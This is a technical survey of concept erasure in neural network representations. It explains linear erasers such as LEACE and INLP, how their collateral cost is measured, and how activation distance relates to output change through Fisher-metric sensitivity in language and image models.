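# Measuring what concept erasure costs a model

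## What concept erasure does and what its cost can mean

Concept erasure is a family of methods for removing a chosen concept, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, from a neural network's internal representations. A representation, also called an activation, is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input at a given layer. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) worked with text and image models whose representations had between 768 and 5,376 numbers each. A concept is any label that people can attach to the input. An eraser is a function that takes a representation and returns an altered one without the concept, though some erasers change the network's weights instead. Researchers who work on image generators also use "concept erasure" to mean stopping a model from drawing particular things, such as golf balls or cassette players, as in *Closed-Form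 Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026).

An eraser can remove other information along with the concept. The leading methods guard against this by keeping the edit small, assuming that a small edit does little damage. Whether that is true depends on what counts as damage.

### Why people read concepts, and why they erase them

To find out whether a representation of 5,000 numbers encodes a concept such as gender, researchers train a probe, which is a classifier, usually a simple one, that learns to predict the concept from the representation. They collect representations with known labels, fit the probe on some of them and check its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold, which divides the space in two with a flat boundary. If the probe is clearly more accurate than always guessing the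 more common label, the concept can be read from the representations at that layer.

A concept can be readable from a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for use by removing the concept from the representations. If the model uses the concept for a task, removal should hurt its performance on that task; if removal changes little, the concept probably mattered little. The difference between the predictions before and after removal serves as an estimate of the concept's influence. This estimate makes most sense for concepts that can be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies erasure only to a disease-detection dataset, because a patient can lack a symptom, whereas changing gender or occupation replaces one value with another, and "no gender" has no obvious meaning.

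The other motive is fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had hiring and loan decisions in mind, where race, gender or age should not affect the outcome. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) adds the case of a data distributor who wants to share representations with customers without revealing the gender or race of the people behind the data. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use CV screening to illustrate a problem. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender can also remove part of what the model needs to recognise a profession.

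### How a linear eraser works

The best-understood erasers are projections. A projection maps the space onto a line, a plane or a larger flat subspace, called its range, and leaves points already in the range unchanged. Its kernel is the set of directions it deletes, so two points that differ only along the kernel map to the same point. The range and kernel together describe the projection completely.

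If representations have only two coordinates, and texts about women and texts about men differ on average only in the horizontal one, the eraser has to delete the horizontal direction. An orthogonal projection does this by moving every point horizontally onto the vertical axis, so (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). It is called orthogonal because points move at right angles to the line they land on. An oblique projection can instead move every point horizontally onto the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, so (3, 2) becomes (2, 2). Both projections have the same kernel, the horizontal direction, and both preserve only the original vertical coordinate. They have different ranges, and the orthogonal projection moves (3, 2) three units while the oblique one moves it one unit.

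The usual target for such an eraser is linear guardedness, the state in which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this state holds exactly when every value of the concept has the same average representation, which is why deleting the horizontal direction was enough in the example. Four methods dominate the comparisons:

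- **Iterative nullspace projection (INLP)**, from *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then projects the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, the directions that have no effect on its output. It trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats until no classifier beats the majority guess. For a two-valued concept each round deletes one more direction.
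- **Mean projection** computes the average representation for each of two classes and deletes the single direction that joins them. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed it because INLP's many rounds put other information at risk.
- **Spectral attribute removal (SAL)**, from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, tabulates how each coordinate co-varies with the concept labels, uses a singular value decomposition to rank directions by the strength of that link, and deletes the top ones. For a two-valued concept it coincides with mean projection.
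- **LEACE**, short for least-squares concept erasure, deletes the same directions as SAL does when SAL removes every direction that co-varies with the concept. It differs in the range, which it chooses so that the representations move as little as possible on average.

Linear guardedness is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and what a newly trained classifier can recover is called leakage. The guarantee also applies only to a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues note that gender may be linearly unreadable across all professions yet readable among the nurses. Even linear classifiers can get around the guarantee when they sort inputs into more than two classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with one cluster of points in each quadrant of the plane,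 where diagonally opposite quadrants share a value of the concept. No straight line separates the two values, but a four-way linear classifier can learn to predict the quadrant, which determines the concept's value.

### Three effects that one score can mix up

Suppose a researcher erases part of speech from a language model and the model's word predictions get worse. Leakage tests can check whether the eraser removed part of speech, but not why the predictions got worse. The model may have used part of speech to choose words, in which case some loss of accuracy is legitimate, meaning that it follows from the removal itself and no eraser could have prevented it. The edit may also have destroyed or scrambled other things the model needed. This loss of information or ability other than the concept is called collateral damage.

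Someone testing what a model relies on wants to measure the legitimate loss, and collateral damage inflates that measurement. Belrose and colleagues warn that a less precise eraser leads researchers to overestimate the concept's causal effect. Someone building a fair classifier has already accepted the legitimate loss.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls to distinguish the effect of losing the property from other damage. The first deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this hurts performance as much as the real erasure, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property. The second attaches the correct value of the property to the erased representation as an extra vector and trains the later layers to use it. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the harm; otherwise, the erasure removed more than intended. They concede that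 this second control is lenient, because the restored label may let the model make up for unrelated losses. The random control is also imperfect, because deleting the same number of directions can produce edits of different sizes. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore compares LEACE with random erasure matched in energy, meaning the squared size of the edit.

A probe can cause an eraser to damage features other than the target concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, imagine a plane with gender on one axis and profession on the other, in data where the two correlate. A probe could classify gender perfectly using the gender axis alone. They prove that it will still tilt towards profession if it maximises the margin between the classes and profession helps to separate the examples nearest the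 boundary. Deleting the tilted direction mixes the two features. A profession classifier that never used gender then loses accuracy, and a researcher running an amnesic test will take the drop as evidence that the classifier relied on gender.

Some of the loss comes from the data rather than the eraser. If profession and gender are correlated, a representation that determines profession exactly also reveals something about gender. An eraser that prevents any classifier, linear or not, from recovering information about gender must therefore remove some information about profession too.

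Researchers test for collateral damage with control concepts, which are labelled properties other than the erased one. Avitan and colleagues use profession as the control when they erase gender, and compare a probe's accuracy on profession before and after the edit. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, take a similar measurement, which they call selectivity. They train their checking probes on separate data, subsampled so that the target and the control are independent, because otherwise a probe for one property could rely on information about the other. A good score on control concepts is evidence that the edit did little collateral damage, but only to the concepts that someone thought to list, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge.

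### Frozen readers and refitted readers

A reader is whatever turns a representation into an answer, whether that is the later layers of the network or a separate classifier. A frozen reader stays as it was before the edit and takes the edited representation as input. A refitted reader is a classifier trained from scratch on the edited representations.

The fairness recipe in *Null It Out* trains a network, freezes everything below its last layer, erases the concept from the frozen layers' output, and retrains the last layer on the result. This suits an engineer who plans to train a new classifier anyway. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also evaluates erasers with classifiers trained after the edit, for both leakage and usefulness. But for someone who wants to know how an existing language model works, a retrained model is no longer the model under study. Canby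 and colleagues raise this objection to earlier critiques of erasure, which tested whether a model could be tuned to use a property again. They argue that what matters for interpreting a model is whether it already uses the property.

Frozen and refitted readers can lead to different conclusions about the same edit. For the point (3, 2), a frozen reader that adds the two coordinates gives 5 before the edit, 2 after projection onto the vertical axis and 4 after projection onto the diagonal, so the oblique projection disturbs it less. For a refitted linear reader, the choice of projection makes no difference, because both preserve the old vertical coordinate, 2, and the reader can reweight it as needed. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections share a kernel, a linear reader refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions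 after either one, provided its loss function has a single best solution. The range matters when the reader is frozen or the refit includes a penalty. LEACE's smaller edit therefore has no advantage over full SAL for a linear reader refitted without a penalty, so any advantage must come from other cases.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies an extreme case, an edit that shrinks some directions without deleting them. The edit is invertible, so an unrestricted linear reader can undo it by changing its own weights and constant. We can't infer from this what text the model will generate after the edit, because generation runs through frozen layers. Shao and colleagues similarly caution that feeding projected vectors to the old classifier without retraining it may hurt performance.

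### What could count as the cost

Researchers have several candidate measures of damage, and they need quite different inputs.

| Measure | What it reports | What it takes as input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | The mean squared size of the change to the representations | Representations before and after the edit, and a norm (a rule for measuring length) |
| Output loss | The edited model's prediction error, usually cross-entropy on text | The full edited model, and text to predict |
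| KL divergence | How far the model's output distribution has moved from the original's | Output probabilities of both models on the same inputs, without correct answers |
| Rate–distortion | The bits needed to describe a representation, weighed against how bad the alterations are | The distribution of representations, and a distortion measure that scores each replacement |
| Mutual information | The bits that the edited representation reveals about the original one, and about the concept | The joint distribution of original, edited version and concept |
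| Task accuracy | The share of correct answers on chosen tasks | Labelled examples, and a reader, frozen or refitted |

Elazar and colleagues reported both word-prediction accuracy and KL divergence, because accuracy only measures whether the model predicts the correct word, while KL divergence captures changes anywhere in the distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures both leakage and usefulness with mutual information, which it acknowledges is hard to estimate from a finite sample. Activation distance is by far the easiest to compute because it doesn't require a task, labels for other concepts, or running the later layers.

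Mean squared change can be a badly wrong measure of the damage an edit does. Suppose the representations are centred on zero and an edit flips the sign of every coordinate. Each point moves by twice its own length, so the mean squared change is four times what it would be if the edit replaced every vector with zeros. Yet flipping loses no information, and a refitted linear reader only has to flip its weights, while zeroing loses everything. A frozen reader can't use the zeros and, if it is a linear two-way classifier with its threshold at zero, gives the opposite answer on every flipped vector.

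Sign-flipping would leave the concept as readable as before, and no one proposes it as an eraser. Comparing edits by size makes more sense with LEACE, which chooses the smallest edit from those that achieve linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues want the edit to be small so that it preserves as much useful information as possible. Holstege and colleagues object that LEACE ignores the model's main task, and that a small average change may not best preserve what the task needs. The two groups disagree about whether, among edits that remove the same concept, a smaller edit does less damage to the model.

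## Activation distance and the eraser that minimises it

A theorem supports Belrose and colleagues in this disagreement. They proved in *LEACE* that their edit is the smallest under a family of size measures, including some that track what a later classifier computes.

### What an affine eraser must delete

For a concept with two values, each input has a label Z that is either 1 or 0. A linear predictor gives a representation x the score β·x + α, where β·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines linear guardedness to mean that, for every convex loss, no such score predicts Z with a lower expected loss than the best constant score. A convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, is one whose graph never curves downwards.

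If the two classes have the same average representation, every linear score also has the same average in both classes. With a convex loss, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality), so replacing each score with its class's average never raises the average loss. Because the two class averages are equal, this replacement gives every example the same score. No linear predictor can therefore do better than the best constant guess, which means the concept is guarded.

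The converse also holds. Let δ be the difference between the two class averages. If δ isn't zero, adding a very small multiple of δ·x to the best constant score raises the average score of inputs with Z = 1 relative to those with Z = 0. For a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, this gives a lower loss than the constant score.

The condition is easier to calculate with when restated as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. In a blog post on a variant of the method, EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, shows that the covariance between the representation and Z equals p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of inputs with Z = 1 (so it is δ/4 when the classes are balanced). The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the averages are equal. For a concept with more than two values, the same condition applies to the 0/1 indicator of each value.

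The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, because accuracy is not convex. Suppose that after an edit every text about a man has the value 0 on some coordinate, while three quarters of the texts about women have −1 and the rest have +3. Both averages are 0, yet with balanced classes a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of the texts correctly. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, would not find that threshold, because it minimises cross-entropy and its best fit here is a constant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that guardedness holds on the sample used to fit the eraser but not automatically on new inputs, since the averages and covariances are estimated from that sample.

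An affine eraser multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b, giving r(x) = Px + b. The cross-covariance C is the matrix of covariances between each coordinate of x and each concept indicator. Erasure changes it to PC, and b has no effect on it. So the eraser guards the concept exactly when PC = 0, that is, when the kernel of P contains every column of C. For a two-valued concept, the only direction P has to delete is δ. For a concept with k values, P has to delete at most k − 1 directions, because the indicators always sum to one and so the columns of C sum to zero.

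### Finding the smallest edit

Guardedness constrains what the kernel must contain but leaves the range open. Belrose and colleagues use that freedom to minimise the activation distance, the average of ‖r(x) − x‖² over the data. They allow any norm that comes from an inner product, which has the form ‖a‖² = aᵀMa, where the matrix M weights each direction of movement and aᵀMa is never negative. If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary Euclidean distance. If M is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, it is Mahalanobis distance, which counts a movement as large if the data rarely vary that much in that direction.

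The constant b is easy to choose. It should keep the overall average representation, μ, where it was, since moving the average only adds distance. The matrix takes three operations:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W, the pseudo-inverse of the square root of the covariance matrix. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction in which the data vary at all.
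2. **Project.** Delete the columns of WC, which are the concept's directions in whitened coordinates, with an orthogonal projection.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W, to restore the original scales and correlations, and add μ back.

If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC, the whole eraser is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Whitening gives the activations equal variance in every direction, so the mean squared distance an edit moves them depends only on the overall size of the entries in I − P. Among the matrices P that satisfy PC = 0, an orthogonal projection makes that size smallest.

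For a two-valued concept the formula reduces to something easier to picture. Every point moves along δ, and only the amount differs from point to point:

r(x) = x − g(x)δ, with g(x) = v·(x − μ) / v·δ and v = S⁺δ,

where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix. Up to scale, v holds the weights of the least-squares linear prediction of Z from x. LEACE therefore moves a point according to how strongly the whole representation suggests the concept. Mean projection also moves points along δ, but it takes the amount from the point's position along δ alone, and that position also varies for reasons unrelated to the concept. If other coordinates account for some of that variation, LEACE leaves it in place. Belrose and colleagues give a two-coordinate example in which this halves the mean squared distance, from 2 to 1.

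The result is a projection, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and it is usually oblique. The matrix of an orthogonal projection is symmetric, whereas W⁺QW is symmetric only if Q and W commute. With two classes, this requires δ to be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is unlikely when coordinates are correlated. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these send each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. Guardedness doesn't determine which subspace the points must land on, so an oblique projection can use one that changes the activations less.

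### Why the choice of norm drops out

The eraser's formula does not contain M, so the same eraser minimises the average squared distance for every fixed inner-product norm. Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance therefore give the same edit.

With two classes, any projection that deletes only δ moves each point x along δ by some amount g(x). Changing the norm changes the length of δ, which multiplies the activation distance of all these erasers by the same factor and so doesn't change their ranking. The best eraser is the one for which g(x) varies least while still closing the gap between the classes. Setting g(x) to a rescaled least-squares prediction of Z achieves this.

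The argument extends to all affine erasers that guard the concept, including those that delete more directions. Any such eraser's edit removes the same covariance with Z as LEACE's, so the difference between the two edits has zero covariance with Z. LEACE's edit depends on x only through the best linear prediction of Z, and an affine function of x that is uncorrelated with Z is also uncorrelated with that prediction. The difference is therefore uncorrelated with LEACE's edit. In any fixed norm, the other eraser's mean squared edit equals LEACE's plus the mean square of the difference, so it can't be smaller than LEACE's.

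The formula also gives the mean squared distance of the edit, which for a two-valued concept is p(1 − p)‖δ‖² / R², where R² is the share of the variance in Z that a linear regression on the representation explains. With balanced classes and an R² of 0.5, this is half the squared length of δ. For a given gap between the class averages, a concept that is harder to predict linearly takes a larger edit, because the eraser shifts points based on less accurate guesses of their labels.

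Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can remove all the information in a representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) applies LEACE with an entire embedding from another source as the "concept". When the cross-covariance matrix C is invertible, the only matrix P that satisfies PC = 0 is zero, so LEACE replaces every representation with the same constant vector. This happens even if the covariances are tiny, as long as every direction in the representation covaries with the concept.

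### The guarantee for a frozen linear reader

Because M can be chosen freely, the result about distances also applies to outputs. Consider a frozen reader that computes w·x + c, and set M = wwᵀ. Then ‖a‖² = (w·a)², which is the squared change in the reader's output when its input moves by a. So for any frozen linear reader, LEACE causes the smallest mean squared change in output of all affine erasers that guard the concept, and computing LEACE does not require knowing w. The same holds for a reader with many outputs, with M chosen to sum their squared changes.

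With two classes, the mean squared change in output is p(1 − p)(w·δ)² / R². A reader whose weights are at right angles to δ gives the same output after erasure as before it. Here M assigns zero length to movements at right angles to w. The theorem allows this, but other erasers can then achieve the same minimum as LEACE.

LEACE minimises the change in a frozen reader's output, and it also minimises the increase in task error if the reader is already the least-squares linear predictor of its target. The errors of such a reader are uncorrelated with every affine function of the representation, including the change that the eraser makes, so the new mean squared error is the old one plus the mean squared change in output. If the reader was not optimal, its errors may correlate with the change, and a larger edit can correct some of them. For a reader that makes yes-or-no decisions, erasure changes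 a decision only when it moves the score across the threshold, so a small average change that affects many borderline cases can flip more decisions than a large one that affects only confident scores.

### What the argument assumes about a whole network

The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and output a probability distribution over the next token. Belrose and colleagues justify the squared norm by noting that it locally approximates any divergence between distributions, such as KL divergence. KL divergence is zero when there is no edit and is never negative, so its slope there is zero and its leading term is quadratic. For a small edit a, it is approximately ½aᵀFa, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. This expression has the form of a squared norm, so if F were the same everywhere, LEACE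 would be optimal for it and nobody would need to estimate F.

The approximation to KL divergence requires small edits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses it for edits made just before the output scores, or logits. There the leading term is half the variance of the change in the logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities. According to the paper, the true KL divergence can be larger or smaller than the approximation when edits are not tiny. LEACE makes the smallest edit that guardedness permits, but that edit may still be too large for the approximation to hold. Applying LEACE at every layer combines several such edits.

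The Pythagorean argument also requires the same norm for every input. It fails when M is the Fisher matrix, which varies with the representation because the later layers respond differently at different points. Another eraser's extra movement is uncorrelated with LEACE's edit on average, but it could still offset that edit where the network is most sensitive.

Work on steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, suggests how much the choice of norm can matter. *FishBack* (2026) observes that adding a probe's own direction amounts to choosing M as the identity matrix. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares this Euclidean choice with Fisher metrics. It fits an edit on four "donor" prompts and measures how much the edit disturbs the model's predictions on separate reference text. When the edits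 had equal effect on the donor prompts, a Fisher metric averaged over four reference prompts gave a KL divergence 2.9 to 6.3 times lower than Euclidean distance did. It also did at least twice as well as a Fisher metric computed from the donor prompts alone, which suggests that a norm fitted to some inputs can be a poor one for others.

Changing the fixed norm can't bring LEACE a similar gain. A steering edit only has to change a single score by a given amount, and many directions do that with edits of different sizes. But an eraser for a two-valued concept has to bring every coordinate's covariance with the concept to zero, so it largely has to move points along δ. To improve on LEACE in this respect, an eraser would have to account for how sensitivity varies between inputs, or be non-affine.

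Low KL divergence from the original model is only one possible goal. It suits a researcher who wants the edited model to behave like the old one in everything but the concept. An engineer who wants good predictions on a task may not care whether they resemble the old ones. Holstege and colleagues object to LEACE on these grounds.

### The comparison on BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested the distance claim on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They used short biographies labelled with gender and profession, and took the vector from BERT's last layer that serves as a summary of the whole text. They erased gender from these vectors with INLP, LEACE and RLACE. RLACE learns a projection by gradient descent while a linear classifier is trained to recover the concept from the projected vectors. After each erasure, they trained logistic regression to recover gender and plotted its accuracy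 against the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors.

LEACE was the only method to bring gender-prediction accuracy down to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster because it computes its answer from a formula.

LEACE had the shortest distance among the methods that guard gender, as the theorem predicts, so the plot is mainly useful for showing how much further the older methods moved the activations. Each additional direction that INLP deletes adds distance, even if little of the concept remained in it. The plot doesn't show whether the shorter distance preserved other information, because both axes concern the edit and the erased concept.

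### Smaller edits and stronger guarantees

LEACE is optimal among affine functions of the representation, but dropping that restriction allows a smaller edit. EleutherAI's oracle LEACE uses each input's true label to subtract (1 − p)δ from every point with Z = 1 and add pδ to every point with Z = 0. With balanced classes, each class moves half of δ towards the other. A later EleutherAI post derives free-form LEACE, which can be any function of the representation but doesn't use the label. Like LEACE, both are optimal for every fixed norm.

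| Eraser | What sets the amount of movement | Mean squared distance, two-valued concept |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | The true label | p(1 − p)‖δ‖² |
| Free-form LEACE | The probability that Z = 1 given the representation | p(1 − p)‖δ‖² / η² |
| LEACE | The best linear prediction of Z | p(1 − p)‖δ‖² / R² |

Here η² is the share of the variance in Z that the best predictor, linear or not, explains. It lies between R² and 1, so the edit in each row of the table is at least as large as the edit in the row above.

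Oracle LEACE makes the smallest edit in the table, but it is also the most dangerous method because it moves points according to their labels and so can add label information to the data. If a coordinate took only whole-number values and half of δ were 0.3, the edited values would end in .7 for one class and .3 for the other, and a nonlinear classifier could identify the class from the decimals. EleutherAI reports from preliminary experiments that networks trained from scratch on such data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group recommends oracle LEACE only for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the edited data. LEACE and free-form LEACE cannot add information about the concept in this way because their edits depend only on the representation. Free-form LEACE is difficult to use in practice because it requires estimating the probability of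 the concept given a representation with thousands of coordinates.

Other extensions make a larger edit to provide a stronger guarantee. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) derives QLEACE, which equalises the covariances of the classes as well as their averages, removing the information that quadratic classifiers would use. It treats each class as a cloud of points and brings all the clouds to a common shape using optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. When applied directly to images, LEACE left a ship easy to recognise, while QLEACE made it harder to make out. QLEACE also lacks LEACE's independence from the norm, because the smallest edit that reshapes a cloud generally depends on how one measures distance.

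*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) combines the two aims by running LEACE first and then a second stage that makes the full distributions of the classes alike. It replaces LEACE's oblique projection with an orthogonal one so that the whole procedure is orthogonal. The new projection no longer minimises the distance and keeps only the guarantee about the kernel.

### From erasing a concept to switching it

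The same mathematics applies to replacing one concept with another. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers edits that change only the inputs with one value of a concept, and finds that the least-squares optimum is to add δ, the difference between the class averages, to each of them. An earlier EleutherAI post derives the same direction from a different criterion. If all we know about a linear reader is that it predicts the concept better than a constant, then δ is the only direction that is certain not to push its score the wrong way. This guarantees that the edit has its intended effect, but doesn't limit the damage.

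A common steering method suppresses a behaviour by computing δ, scaling it to unit length and projecting it out of the activations. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and unit variance in every direction. Otherwise, it removes the same direction but changes the activations more than necessary.

Gaintseva and colleagues then change the constraint. LEACE-Switch reverses the sign of the covariance between representation and concept instead of setting it to zero, and the best affine edit is LEACE's edit made twice as long. This swaps the two concepts. MidSteer, short for minimal disturbance concept steering, works in one direction only, giving the source concept the covariance that the target concept had. If the target is constant, its covariance is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. They prove minimality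 for Euclidean distance, but the Pythagorean argument also applies to their constraint, so MidSteer is optimal for every fixed norm.

Their experiments offer some evidence on whether moving activations less does less damage. In the image generator SDXL, they switched "horse" to "motorcycle" and compared plain steering with the two methods that take covariances into account. All three turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. They measured side effects on prompts for unrelated subjects using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as two sets of images become less alike.

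| Prompt | Plain steering | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 42.7 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| Pig | 18.9 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Dog | 28.6 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Legislator | 24.6 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

The minimal edits changed pictures of animals less and pictures of legislators slightly more. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the edits minimise an average over all the data, not the change for each kind of input. On prompts for motorcycles, LEACE-Switch scored 207.6 and MidSteer 12.7, because LEACE-Switch turns motorcycles back into horses.

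The gap was wider in a language model. Gaintseva and colleagues switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. At the highest strength in their main comparison, plain steering cut the score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10 without reducing toxicity. MidSteer reduced toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281, with a preservation score of 8.48. LEACE-Switch preserved unrelated concepts equally well but reduced toxicity only to 0.346. The methods impose different constraints and had different effects on toxicity, so activation distance may not fully explain the gap.

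### What the smallest edit leaves intact

Even a minimal edit can't preserve a feature whose direction nearly coincides with the one being deleted. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) analyses two features whose unit directions have cosine similarity ρ. An orthogonal projection that deletes one feature leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length, or 19% if ρ is 0.9. Another linear map can delete the first feature and keep the second at full length, but it must stretch some other direction by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), about 2.3 times in this case. This minimum grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. LEACE's objective has no term for preserving a chosen feature.

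*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found such a loss in practice. The researchers used LEACE to delete the single direction that tracks how extended an object looks, then tested whether probes could still read its redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. After the encoder, the erasure lowered the probe's R² from 0.918 to 0.865. A control eraser, which deleted one direction fitted to shuffled labels, lowered it to 0.908. The drop under the real eraser was twice as large at the output of the first block, so later layers restored some of the missing information. Distant galaxies tend to look smaller, so part of the loss may be a legitimate result of erasing how extended they look.

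In broader tests, LEACE's side effects on control concepts are mild. Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender or safety from 13 language models, for a total of 39 settings. With LEACE, accuracy on the control concept fell by at most one percentage point in 38 settings and at most three in the other. However, a newly trained nonlinear probe still predicted the erased concept 18 to 19 points better on average than guessing the majority class. A minimal edit for linear guardedness may have mild side effects partly because it leaves so much of the concept in place.

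Their own method, MANCE, removes what nonlinear probes can find, and limits damage by a rule other than minimal distance. It assumes that natural inputs produce representations near a curved surface of lower dimension, called a manifold. It trains a nonlinear probe and retrains it every eight rounds on the edited representations. In each round, it finds the direction that would most change the current probe's prediction and keeps only the part of that direction along which neighbouring natural representations vary. It limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours.

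A test of the rule compared the best version of MANCE with a variant that could step in any direction. MANCE stayed within the one-point budget in 33 of 39 settings and left 1.6 points of leakage in the settings it covered. The variant stayed within budget in 20 and left 5.7 points in the settings it covered. The test gave both methods the same average step coefficient, but a method multiplies its coefficient by the representation's component in the chosen direction, so the two could still have moved points different distances.

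## Why edits of equal size have unequal effects

LEACE makes the smallest edit under every norm that is the same for all inputs, but a language model's sensitivity to edits varies by input. How much an edit changes the model's predictions depends on the edit's direction and the activation it is applied to. For large edits, the change also depends on whether the edit crosses a boundary between regions of activation space that lead to different outputs.

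### From a small edit to a change in the output

*FishBack* calculates the effect of a small edit by following it through the rest of the network. Let h be the activation at the edited layer, d the edit, and λ the activation after the last layer. The Jacobian J is a matrix that contains the rate at which each number in λ changes with each number in h. To a first approximation, editing h by d changes λ by Jd.

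The model then multiplies λ by a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector, to get that token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Let H be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. H is the Fisher information of the output as seen from the last layer. The variance of the logit changes is then (Jd)ᵀH(Jd), half of which approximates the KL divergence. An edit that raises every logit equally costs nothing, since it leaves the probabilities alone. Written in terms of the original edit, the cost is

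KL ≈ ½ dᵀG(h)d, with G(h) = JᵀHJ.

G is the Fisher metric H, pulled back through J to the layer of the edit. G depends on the activation h because both J and H do. J changes with h because the later layers are nonlinear, and H changes because h affects the output probabilities.

The effect of H is easy to see in a model with only two possible tokens. If the first token has probability p and an edit changes the gap between the two logits by t, the formula estimates the KL divergence as ½p(1 − p)t². The table compares this estimate with the exact value for edits that lower the first token's logit relative to the second's.

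| Change in logit gap | p = 0.5, formula | p = 0.5, exact | p = 0.99, formula | p = 0.99, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.079 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 3.31 | 0.32 | 3.35 |

An edit of size 1 does about 17 times as much damage to the undecided prediction as to the confident one. At size 8, the damage to both is nearly the same, but the formula overstates it for the undecided prediction by a factor of 2.4 and understates it for the confident one by a factor of more than 10.

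### How uneven the sensitivity is

The effect of a fixed-length edit along one of G's principal axes, or eigenvectors, is proportional to that axis's eigenvalue. *FishBack* computed G exactly for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, and found that the largest eigenvalue was typically tens of millions of times the smallest. The effective rank, an approximate count of the directions that account for most of the sensitivity, had a median of 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, it was between 3 and 6, but these figures come from an approximation of G that kept only the 50 most sensitive directions.

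Edits along most directions therefore barely change the next-token prediction. A long edit could have almost no effect if it avoided the few sensitive directions, while a much shorter edit along one of them could change the prediction completely.

Measuring distance the wrong way does not always make an edit millions of times more damaging. Suppose two axes have eigenvalues 100 and 1, and a steering edit has to raise a concept's score by a fixed amount. If the score depends equally on both axes, the shortest edit moves equally along both and does about 25 times as much damage as the best edit, which moves almost entirely along the axis with eigenvalue 1. If the score depends on only one axis, the shortest edit is also the least damaging.

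In real models the penalty was much smaller than 25. *FishBack* steered verbs between forms such as "run" and "runs", once with G and once with ordinary Euclidean distance, and compared the two methods when they changed the verb form's probability by the same amount. The Euclidean version changed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. For the two larger models, these medians cover only early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the difference was no longer significant.

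### The same eraser on different inputs

Changing direction in this way can't reduce the damage from erasing a two-valued concept. Some erasers for such a concept move each point x along δ, the difference between the class averages, by an amount g(x). In the small-edit approximation, their average damage is half the average of g(x)² × δᵀG(x)δ. If sensitivity along δ is unrelated to how far the erasers move each point, this average is the average of g(x)² times the average of δᵀG(x)δ. The second factor is the same for all these erasers, so ranking them by average squared distance also ranks them by damage.

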